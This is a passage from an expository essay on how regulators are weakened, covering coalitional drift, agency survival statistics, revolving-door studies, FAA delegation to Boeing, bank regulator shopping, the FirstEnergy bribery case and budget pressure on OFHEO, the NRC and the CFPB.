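*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) treats an agency's structure and procedures as an agreement between legislators and the president. Each would like to pull the agency away from that agreement later, so they write rules that make this difficult. In a commentary on the paper, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued that protecting the agreement against the agency's own officials leaves it more exposed to later governments, and vice versa. If a government can dismiss a regulator's head at will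 and sets the regulator's budget every year, it can quickly correct an official who ignores its wishes, but the next government inherits the same controls and can use them for the opposite purpose. A long fixed term and a separate source of money would restrain the next government, but would also leave the present one with little recourse if the official ignored its wishes.

A legislature can abandon the purpose it gave a regulator even without an election. *The political economy of state reform* (Shepsle, 1999) explains, using voting theory, that a majority may always exist for reversing the last decision. For example, if three parties with equal numbers of seats choose between a strong regulator, a weak one and none, then whichever option they choose, a majority may prefer another.

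- Party A ranks them strong, weak, none.
- Party B ranks them weak, none, strong.
- Party C ranks them none, strong, weak, because it thinks a weak regulator would only serve the largest firms.

A and C can outvote B to replace a weak regulator with a strong one. B and C can then outvote A to abolish it, and A and B can outvote C to bring back a weak one. In practice, legislatures reverse themselves less often than this suggests. Shepsle gives two reasons. Reopening a decision takes time and effort, and procedural rules let committee chairs and others keep a proposal off the agenda. An election can remove both obstacles by bringing in people who think the effort is worthwhile and who control the agenda.

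The ICC's gains under Roosevelt and its turn towards the railways in the more conservative 1920s fit this explanation well. The CAB fits only a loose version of it. Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress both when they created the board in 1938 and when they voted to abolish it in 1978. The party's leaders had first seen airline regulation as a cure for ruinous competition, but by 1978 they saw it as a cause of high prices. The ICC's abolition does not follow party lines neatly either, since a Republican Congress passed the law and a Democratic president signed it.

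Drift can also undo a reform that weakens a regulator, because firms that lose protection have reason to ask for it back. The political scientist Eric Patashnik argued in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform lasts when it breaks up the institutions that supported the old policy and leads people to invest on the assumption that the new one will stay. Airline deregulation closed the agency to which the old airlines could have appealed, and airlines rebuilt their networks around large hub airports, which would have made a return to the old route licences very expensive. The American tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left Congress as free as before to grant new ones, which Congress soon did.

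The same reasoning applies to a new regulator. If firms buy equipment, train staff and sign contracts on the assumption that a rule will last, some of them will lose money if the rule is removed, so they may defend it. A new regulator whose rules have not yet led firms to invest has fewer firms with a reason to defend it.

### How long agencies and programmes last

We cannot tell from one or two famous commissions whether age or politics matters more. For a long time, the main statistical evidence suggested that neither did much harm, because government agencies rarely ended. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of the 421 American agencies he studied had ended. But he looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed every agency that Congress or a president created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

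Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by using the official government manual to identify federal agencies that began work between 1946 and 1997, then following all those he found except advisory, research and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%, although the article prints 62%) had ended by the close of 1997. His main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years (one agency observed for one year), so the average risk of termination was about 4% a year.

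Lewis then asked what raised that risk. He recorded whether the president and the House majority came from the same parties as when the agency began, and whether one party now controlled both. He also allowed for war, unemployment, the agency's legal basis and several other factors. The risk was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. An agency that faces the average risk of 4% a year has about a 66% chance of lasting ten years. If its annual risk is 67% higher, that chance falls to about 50%.

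The risk was greatest when control passed completely from one party to the other. Lewis adds the separate effects together and reports a 236% increase. But effects multiply in this type of statistical model, so his published coefficients imply a risk nearly five times as high as under divided government with no change of party. A change in the House majority made little difference unless the presidency changed too.

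These results fit coalitional drift better than the life cycle. Lewis's method compares agencies of the same age, so ageing cannot explain the effect of a hostile president. Poor performance is also unlikely to explain all of the effect, because parties disagree about how to respond to failure. When Congress found outside influence on the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's lending in 1950 and 1951, both parties accepted that there was a problem, but Democrats wanted to reorganise the agency and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

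The same method does not measure the effect of age itself. Daniel Carpenter, in work that Lewis reviews, found that federal agencies' risk of closure neither rose nor fell steadily as they aged. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) suggest that this is because politicians have reason to wait and see how a new agency performs, since they cannot know in advance whether it will do what they want, and closing it is costly and irreversible.

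Programmes show a similar pattern. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examined how American federal programmes were cut, restructured or ended. It covered 2,059 programmes begun between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes were more likely to end, change or lose money when the parties' strength in Congress differed greatly from when the programmes began, and many ended in Ronald Reagan's first year as president. Patashnik, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, said the study found that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years, when it is most vulnerable. That adds up to a 34% to 40% chance over the decade. Bernstein's theory would predict the greatest weakness much later.

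But most of the agencies in these figures were not independent regulators. Some were small offices that a president could create and close by order. Lewis found that agencies based on statute were about half as likely to end as those based on executive action, so a typical regulator, which has a statutory basis, should be safer than the average agency. He also counts an agency as terminated if it changed its name, location and functions but kept some of its staff and work. This partly explains why the risk was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government to fight.

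An agency's survival is also a poor measure of its strength. A commission in the old age Bernstein described might last for decades because it no longer troubled anyone. The ICC lost much of its control over railways and trucking in 1980, but a study that recorded only whether agencies still existed would have shown no change until it was abolished fifteen years later.

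## How does an industry influence its regulator from day to day?

A regulator can also weaken while its statute, budget and leaders stay the same, because much of its power lies in routine decisions, such as whether to accept a firm's safety figures or drop an investigation. Firms can influence those decisions by controlling what the regulator knows, hiring its staff, carrying out inspections on its behalf, moving to a more lenient regulator or, occasionally, bribery.

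### Dependence on the firm's information

A firm knows its own equipment better than outsiders do, so a regulator usually starts from the firm's analysis. Suppose a nuclear operator studies five hazards, finds that its plant would survive three of them, and submits only those three studies. The regulator could check every calculation and find no errors, but it wouldn't discover the other two hazards unless it had engineers who could do such studies themselves.

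Before 2011 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of them melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the electricity companies had captured their regulators.

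According to the commission, NISA and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the risk, but gave it no specific instructions to do so. Another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had earlier told the companies they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power. It then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

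NISA had the essential fact about the tsunami and did not act on it, so ignorance was only part of the problem. The commission found that the regulators had less expertise than the companies and shared their wish to keep existing reactors running. A strict new rule would have implied that reactors the government had already approved were unsafe, which could have helped residents who were suing to close them.

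The commission also described how the companies lobbied against stricter rules, which is the kind of evidence of intent and action that Carpenter and Moss ask for. But the ministry also wanted more nuclear power, and the commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, so the company's influence is hard to separate from government policy. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed national habits such as a reluctance to question authority. That explanation is too broad to test, and the decisions about power loss are better evidence. In September 2012 the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the ministry.

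### The prospect of a job

The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, can make officials more lenient or stricter. An official may go easy on a firm in the hope of working there, which researchers call the rent-seeking hypothesis. But a firm may prefer to hire someone who knows the rules thoroughly, and an official can demonstrate that knowledge by enforcing them strictly, which is called the human capital hypothesis. The two best-known American studies differ on which effect is stronger.

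*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found leniency among US patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent, usually after negotiating with the inventor's law firm. Law firms pay more than the patent office and like to hire former examiners. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and usually do so without much checking.

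The study, a working paper revised in 2024, covers about 1.02 million patent applications from 2001 to 2015. Examiners who later joined a law firm granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to that firm than to others, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

An examiner might also favour a firm for honest reasons. In simplified form, Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the decision as

y = θx + η

Here y is the protection the examiner grants, x is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm, and η is the protection the examiner honestly thinks the firm deserves. Capture means that θ is above zero. If examiners want to join the firms whose applications they admire, x and η rise together, so a firm could receive more patents from examiners it later hires even if θ were zero.

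Two features of the study make this innocent explanation less likely. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit almost at random, so examiners cannot pick easy ones from a favourite firm. The study also adjusts for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was with other examiners. Suppose an examiner is about as strict as her colleagues, who grant 65% of a firm's applications. If she grants 74% of the firm's applications that she reviews and then joins the firm, the study measures the extra 9 percentage points.

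The examiners also favoured other firms that might have hired them, granting 6.2% to 11% more patents to those in the same postal district as their eventual employer. The favouritism towards future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. Patents that went to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker. These findings do not prove that examiners and firms made deals because, as Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge, an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

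At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, the evidence mostly points the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive. It did not use the SEC's win rate, because 93% of cases ended in a settlement, which can be tough or lenient.

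SEC lawyers who left for law firms had won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but their cases were no more likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The differences were larger for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

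More able lawyers might both win more and receive more job offers, so the researchers controlled for experience and for whether a lawyer had attended an Ivy League law school. The results held. There were also some signs of rent-seeking. On some measures, lawyers who later joined specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their future firm employed many former SEC staff.

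The study covers only what happens after the SEC files a civil case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could recommend no charges before that point, and the SEC does not publish data on people it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive.

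The two studies can both be right, partly because they make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann ask whether an examiner treats a future employer better than other firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly ask whether lawyers who leave are tougher overall than those who stay. Suppose an SEC lawyer wins 20% more than her colleagues would in nine cases, but 10% less in a tenth case against a client of the firm she hopes to join. On average she looks 17% tougher, even though she went easier on that client. DeHaan and colleagues also looked at cases against law firms that had defended clients alongside the lawyer's future employer, and do not report weaker enforcement there, but this is only an indirect test.

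Private employers also value different things in SEC lawyers and patent examiners. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who can handle hard cases, and an SEC lawyer can show that skill to every firm in the field by pursuing a tough case. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people notice except the firm that benefits, so leniency is easier to hide from everyone else. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that the wider research also finds different effects in different agencies. A ban on all moves from regulator to industry, or a cooling-off period before them, could therefore prevent favouritism in one agency and discourage good work in another.

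### Inspection by the firm's own staff

A regulator with too few staff can authorise a firm's employees to check the firm's work. These employees already know the product, and the regulator does not have to pay them. But the firm still decides their pay and promotion, so they may hesitate to report a problem that would delay a sale.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated work in this way for more than fifty years, and so have its counterparts abroad. Under a programme it created in 2005, an aircraft manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. These employees were meant to approve familiar, low-risk designs while the FAA reviewed anything new or critical to safety. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

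*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, documents how this influence worked for one aircraft. The 737 MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without the pilots' command. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two of that type. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

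In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Several investigations concluded that the FAA should have kept some of these tasks.

Delegation also affected what the FAA learned. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might require more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a situation the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test. The rules did not require them to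 tell the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them did.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

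Boeing's influence also reached FAA managers, who overruled their technical specialists and sided with the company on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an internal FAA survey in 2020, 56% of staff in its certification service said there was too much outside influence on the agency and it was affecting safety.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. But much of the evidence about MCAS comes from Boeing's own emails, minutes and survey, which show that employees deliberately played down MCAS to avoid costs. The evidence that Boeing caused the growth in delegation is weaker. Congress had authorised the practice, aircraft had become more complex,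 and the FAA had limited staff. The FAA may have given up much of its ability to check Boeing's work for its own reasons, and Boeing then took advantage of this.

The FAA later took back some of this work, then returned part of it. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, forbids companies to interfere with those employees' work, and requires manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems. It also limits the FAA's ability to delegate certification of critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

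In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production and increasing inspections. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. That month it also proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the authorised employees to approve a MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the authorised employee thought the plane did not meet the standards. If that is true, the pressure the committee described continued after Congress banned it.

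### A choice between regulators

A regulator has a reason to be lenient when firms can leave it for another regulator, even if no firm asks for leniency. American banks can choose a national charter, which puts them under a federal regulator, or a state charter, which puts them under a state regulator and one of two federal ones. The regulator of national banks and the state regulators charge fees to the banks they supervise, so each loses income when a large bank leaves for the other kind of charter.

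Comparing lenient and strict regulators is difficult because banks choose between them. If banks under a lenient regulator fail more often, its leniency may have caused the failures, or risky banks may have chosen it because it was lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing how state and federal examiners rated the same banks. Under a 1994 law, these examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, so a bank's condition does not determine which agency inspects it. Both groups use the same rating system, which makes their ratings comparable.

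Federal examiners lowered state banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The sample covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of state banks with assets below $10 billion and ratings in the best three of five grades. State examiners also raised ratings more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was largest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

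Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios under federal examiners, which suggests they were acknowledging and correcting problems. Some of these changes began as the federal examination approached. If banks made them before the stricter examiners arrived, the difference in strictness is larger than the ratings show.

Leniency appears to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures, and failed banks' assets sold for less there. A bank that received much better ratings from state examiners than from federal ones was also more likely to fail later. These are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, which relies on the fixed rotation.

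State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. The evidence did not support the idea that they were lenient in return for future jobs. These findings do not fit a simple story of capture. An official who avoids closing a local bank during a recession may be trying to protect borrowers and workers rather than to serve the bank's owners, although the owners gain as well.

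The rotation prevents a bank from choosing its examiner for a particular inspection, so the study measures how much leniency a bank could gain by choosing, but not how often banks choose a regulator for that reason. There is some evidence that they do, since banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were compared with federal ones. Alternating between a strict and a lenient regulator can also weaken oversight. Before the 1994 law, state and federal agencies both oversaw these banks in every period, and supervision became more lenient when the agencies began to alternate.

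### Bribery at an electricity monopoly

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof is easiest to meet when a company admits what it paid for. FirstEnergy owns local electricity networks in Ohio, which are natural monopolies, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates what they charge. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted that shortly before Samuel Randazzo became the commission's chair in 2019, it paid $4.3 million to a company he controlled to secure his help as chair. Later in 2019, the commission cancelled a full review of FirstEnergy's rates, due in 2024, which the company expected to reduce its income.

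FirstEnergy also admitted its part in paying about $60 million to a political group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives. Householder helped pass a 2019 law that would have made electricity customers pay more than $1 billion to support two nuclear plants owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. Laffont and Tirole's bonus for honest reports could not have worked here, because the company was also paying a leader of the legislature.

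FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty under the agreement, and Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021 before customers had paid for them. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering in 2023, a judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in May 2025. Randazzo pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges and died in April 2024, before trial. State prosecutors charged FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Charles Jones, and a former senior vice president, Michael Dowling, in February 2024. Federal prosecutors charged them in January 2025, and both pleaded not guilty. In November 2025 the commission Randazzo once led ordered FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities to pay about $250 million in penalties and refunds to customers.

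## How do budgets weaken a regulator?

A shortage of money makes a regulator more dependent on the industry it regulates. The FAA left much of its inspection work to Boeing partly because it had too few staff, and state bank examiners were more lenient when their agencies lacked funds. A legislature or president can create this shortage deliberately, often more easily than they could repeal the regulator's powers.

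### Who controls the money

Most American federal agencies depend on an annual appropriation, a law that lets them spend a set amount for one year. They have to ask Congress for money again each year, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), and either chamber can block it by not acting. One hostile chamber can therefore restrict an agency's budget, while repealing one of the agency's powers takes both chambers and usually the president's signature.

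Other regulators charge fees to the firms they oversee, but this protects them little if the legislature still decides each year how much they may collect. A regulator that sets its own fees is safer, because it can raise more as its work grows. A few regulators get their money from another public body, such as a central bank.

| Funding model | Who pays | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Taxpayers | The legislature, every year |
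| Fees that need annual approval | Regulated firms | The legislature, every year |
| Fees the regulator sets | Regulated firms | The legislature, by changing the law; firms, if they can move to another regulator |
| Transfer from another body | That body | The legislature, by changing the law; the regulator's head, if the head has to request the money |

### Cuts, threats, bans and standstills

If a legislature cuts a regulator's budget, the regulator has to drop staff or work, and everyone can see who voted for the cut. Threatening a cut can be more useful to a politician, because the regulator may change its decisions to avoid it, and its accounts then show no sign of the pressure.

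A legislature can also leave a regulator's total budget unchanged but forbid spending on one activity. Suppose a utility regulator has the power to investigate overcharging, but its budget law bars it from spending anything on investigations of water companies. The regulator keeps its legal power to investigate those companies but cannot use it.

A fixed budget weakens a regulator when the industry grows. Suppose a regulator has $100 million a year to oversee 1,000 data centres, or $100,000 for each. If the number of data centres grows by 30% a year, there are 2,856 after four years, and the same budget provides about $35,000 for each, 35% of the original amount. With inflation of 3% a year, that $35,000 would buy only about 31% as much as the original $100,000 did. In general, if the regulated activity grows at an annual rate g, the budget per unit of activity after t years is 1/(1 + g)^t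 of its original level, before inflation.

The practical loss may be smaller, because inspecting the hundredth site of a familiar design takes less work than the first. But the regulator would still need $286 million to keep pace, before inflation, and a legislator who refuses the increase can truthfully say that nobody has cut the regulator's budget. When Congress cannot agree on a new budget, it often extends the old one, so funding can stay flat even if nobody argues for a freeze.

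### The overseer of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders, which can then use the money to lend again. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to make sure the two companies could survive heavy losses. The companies paid for OFHEO, but it could charge them only "to the extent appropriated", according to the housing department's *Congressional Justifications for 1998 Budget Estimates*. Congress therefore had to approve any increase in OFHEO's budget, even though taxpayers would pay none of it. This meant the companies could try to limit their own supervision by lobbying the committees that wrote the budget.

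Other American financial regulators, including the one for national banks, set their own charges. In its budget for 2003, George W. Bush's administration proposed the same for OFHEO, so it could respond quickly to changes in the companies' finances. Inside Mortgage Finance's *OFHEO Facing Opposition in Bid to be Removed From Appropriations Process* reported "surprisingly stiff opposition" to the plan. Even Bush's housing secretary, Mel Martinez, reportedly told legislators that he wanted to keep annual approval of OFHEO's budget. Inside Mortgage Finance's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Again Cuts Down White House Budget Request* reported that a House subcommittee had repeatedly cut budget requests for OFHEO that presidents of both parties had supported.

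Annual budget approval became a serious handicap for OFHEO after Freddie Mac had to correct its reported earnings by $5 billion. OFHEO had to wait for Congress to grant the money it needed to investigate Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. The White House asked for a 48% increase in OFHEO's budget, to $59.2 million, according to National Mortgage News' *White House seeks more money for OFHEO*. Senate appropriators also tried to reserve 60% of the budget for licensed auditors and their support. OFHEO objected that this served no purpose and could harm its other work, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO questions funding restrictions*. OFHEO later spent more than $16 million, a quarter of its budget, on legal action against the companies' former executives.

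Congress raised OFHEO's budget from about $15 million in the mid-1990s to $66 million in 2008, but about half of the increase came after Freddie Mac's misstatement, when much of the damage had already happened.

There is direct evidence that Fannie Mae tried to use the budget against its regulator, OFHEO. OFHEO's 2006 report on the company's accounts found that senior managers had directed lobbyists to seek a clause in a budget bill that would cut OFHEO's funding until its director was gone. OFHEO had a stake in this finding because it was the target. The finding also does not show that the companies caused the House subcommittee's cuts or Martinez's change of position, since legislators often have their own reasons for wanting to keep control of an agency's spending.

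OFHEO's other main problem was its weak legal powers, which more money would not have fixed. It could make a company shrink its holdings only if the company was already seriously short of capital, according to a 2005 House debate in the Congressional Record. In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose director sets and collects the companies' fees without annual approval. Less than two months later, the government took control of both companies to prevent their collapse.

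### The 1998 threat to the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, also charges fees to the firms it regulates, but Congress must approve its budget. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for that budget, threatened to cut it because he thought the commission's rules were too strict.

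Accounts differ on the size of the threatened cut. A common figure is about a third of the commission's budget. Mother Jones' *Senator Strangelove* (1999) gives $90 million, which would have been about a fifth of the roughly $470 million budget. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and critic of the commission, put it at 40% in San Onofre Safety's *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget* (2012), a page on a campaign website. The threat was real, whatever its size. In NRC's *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), made on 3 June, the day before a Senate committee considered the budget, chairman Shirley Ann Jackson warned of "major reductions".

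Congress did not make the cut, and the commission's 1999 budget was almost the same as the year before, but the commission still changed. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, Senator James Inhofe listed the changes since July 1998: a programme to renew plants' licences, reforms to enforcement, and a move towards risk-based regulation. In 2000 the commission also replaced its inspection system, which had graded plants periodically and relied heavily on officials' judgement. The new system combined measurements that the plants reported with a basic programme of inspections, and it rated each fault by how much it raised the risk of an accident. Plants with serious faults received extra inspections.

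To Lochbaum, the Senate's threat marked the day the commission "stopped pretending to be an aggressive regulator". The commission's defenders argue that the new system was better, because inspectors who spend 600 hours on emergency cooling may prevent more accidents than inspectors who spend 1,000 hours on everything from cooling to paperwork. The commission had endorsed wider use of risk estimates in 1995, so it did not invent the idea to satisfy Domenici. Safety critics were unhappy with the old approach too. In July testimony, the NRC (1998) pointed out that the industry accused it of over-regulation, while Congress's auditors and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, accused it of failing to insist on clear standards.

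Both descriptions could be accurate. The threat probably sped up a reform that had already begun, and it gave the commission a reason to choose the parts that saved the industry money. A risk-based system also works only if its risk estimates are right, and this one relied partly on figures from the plants themselves.

Domenici's chief of staff told Mother Jones that the senator himself wanted to revive the national debate on nuclear power. Joe Colvin, president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, urged senators to authorise the commission's budget only one year at a time, according to Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*. That would have let Congress keep up the pressure while the commission reformed itself. This is strong evidence that the industry saw the budget as a way to influence its regulator,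 but it does not show that the industry asked Domenici to make his threat.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to protect people who borrow, save or make payments, and gave it more financial independence than OFHEO or the NRC had. The director decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs, up to a legal cap, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has to transfer that amount. Congress does not have to vote on the bureau's funding each year.

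The industry challenged this arrangement in court. Payday lenders make small, short-term loans at high interest. In 2017 the bureau limited their further attempts to withdraw money from a borrower's account after two had failed. Two trade associations sued to overturn the rule, arguing that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed about the funding, but in May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. It held that Congress only has to identify a source of public money and a purpose for it.

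Congress could still lower the cap after that ruling, and in 2025 it did. Republicans put the reduction into a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority, as long as its provisions met strict budget rules. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, first proposed a cap of zero, but the official who advises the Senate on its rules reportedly found that this did not comply. The final law, which President Trump signed on 4 July, lowered the cap for 2025 from $823 million to about $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* (2025). The bureau had requested $729 million in 2024. The cap still rises with wages, but not with the amount of lending the bureau oversees.

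The lawyers Mogilnicki and Bartholomew (2025) argued in *What's Next For CFPB After 'Big Beautiful' Funding Cuts* that the lower funding cap was unlikely to have a separate effect in the short run, because the administration already planned to shrink the bureau. The timing supports their argument, since the bureau's new leaders ordered staff to stop work in February 2025, five months before the law passed. That order paused 274 examinations of firms and 189 monitoring reviews, according to an inspector general's findings reported in National Law Review's *Inspector General Releases Report on Impact of CFPB Cutbacks*.

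The Federal Reserve gives the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only the money its director requests, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020 the president has been able to dismiss the director at will. A president who wants the bureau to run out of money can therefore replace the director with someone who will not request funding.

In November 2025 Russell Vought, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stopped asking the Federal Reserve for money. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and he relied on a Justice Department opinion that "earnings" means what remains after interest. The Federal Reserve was then making a loss by that measure, so under this reading the bureau had nothing to draw on. Suppose the Federal Reserve takes in $100 billion and pays $110 billion in interest. The bureau can draw on $100 billion if "earnings"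 means income before expenses, but nothing under the Justice Department's reading.

Three federal judges rejected this reading of the CFPB's funding statute between December 2025 and September 2026 (National Law Review, *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*). The third, Ann Aiken in Oregon, noted that the Justice Department had deducted interest but no other expenses. She also held that the acting director had a duty to request the money the bureau needed. By then the administration had already suspended its refusal to do so, according to Hill (2026, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*).

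Courts also blocked mass layoffs. The administration first tried to dismiss about 90% of the staff, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), then proposed a smaller cut of about two-thirds in 2026. Many employees left anyway. According to official figures quoted in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, and the 2026 plan would leave 556. In July 2026 a judge paused the case over the plan so that Trump's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, could review the plan if the Senate confirmed him. A Senate committee approved his nomination in September on a party-line vote.

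The bureau does far less than its remaining staff and money would allow. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and has started one new enforcement case under its new priorities. It previously started between 8 and 56 a year. The bureau says these changes reduce the burden on firms and keep it within its legal authority. Lack of money cannot explain them. In July 2026 the bureau's finance chief told a court that it could afford its current staff indefinitely under the new cap, partly because so many people had left, according to Mondaq's *CFPB And NTEU Jointly Seek, And Obtain, Stay Of Litigation*.

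Vought stated the political motive openly. Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers* reports that he told a House panel the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and asked for tighter limits on its funding and powers. The payday lenders' lawsuit was clearly an industry attack on the bureau's funding, but it failed. Financial firms gained when the administration closed cases against them, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard, that gain alone does not prove the firms caused the closures.

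The lower cap will matter more if a later president wants to rebuild the bureau. A new director could resume examinations immediately and hire some staff, but could not return to the 2024 budget with money from the Federal Reserve alone. The bureau would need Congress to raise the cap or appropriate extra money, a dependence its founders had tried to avoid.

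## How do changes of mandate weaken a regulator?

A legislature can restore a regulator's budget at the next annual vote, but a change to the regulator's mandate (the duties, powers and industries the law gives it) usually lasts until a new majority changes the law again. Politicians can change a mandate in four ways: they can tell the regulator to promote the industry as well as restrain it, take away one of its powers, put part of the market outside its jurisdiction, or abolish it and move its work to another body.

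### A duty to promote the industry

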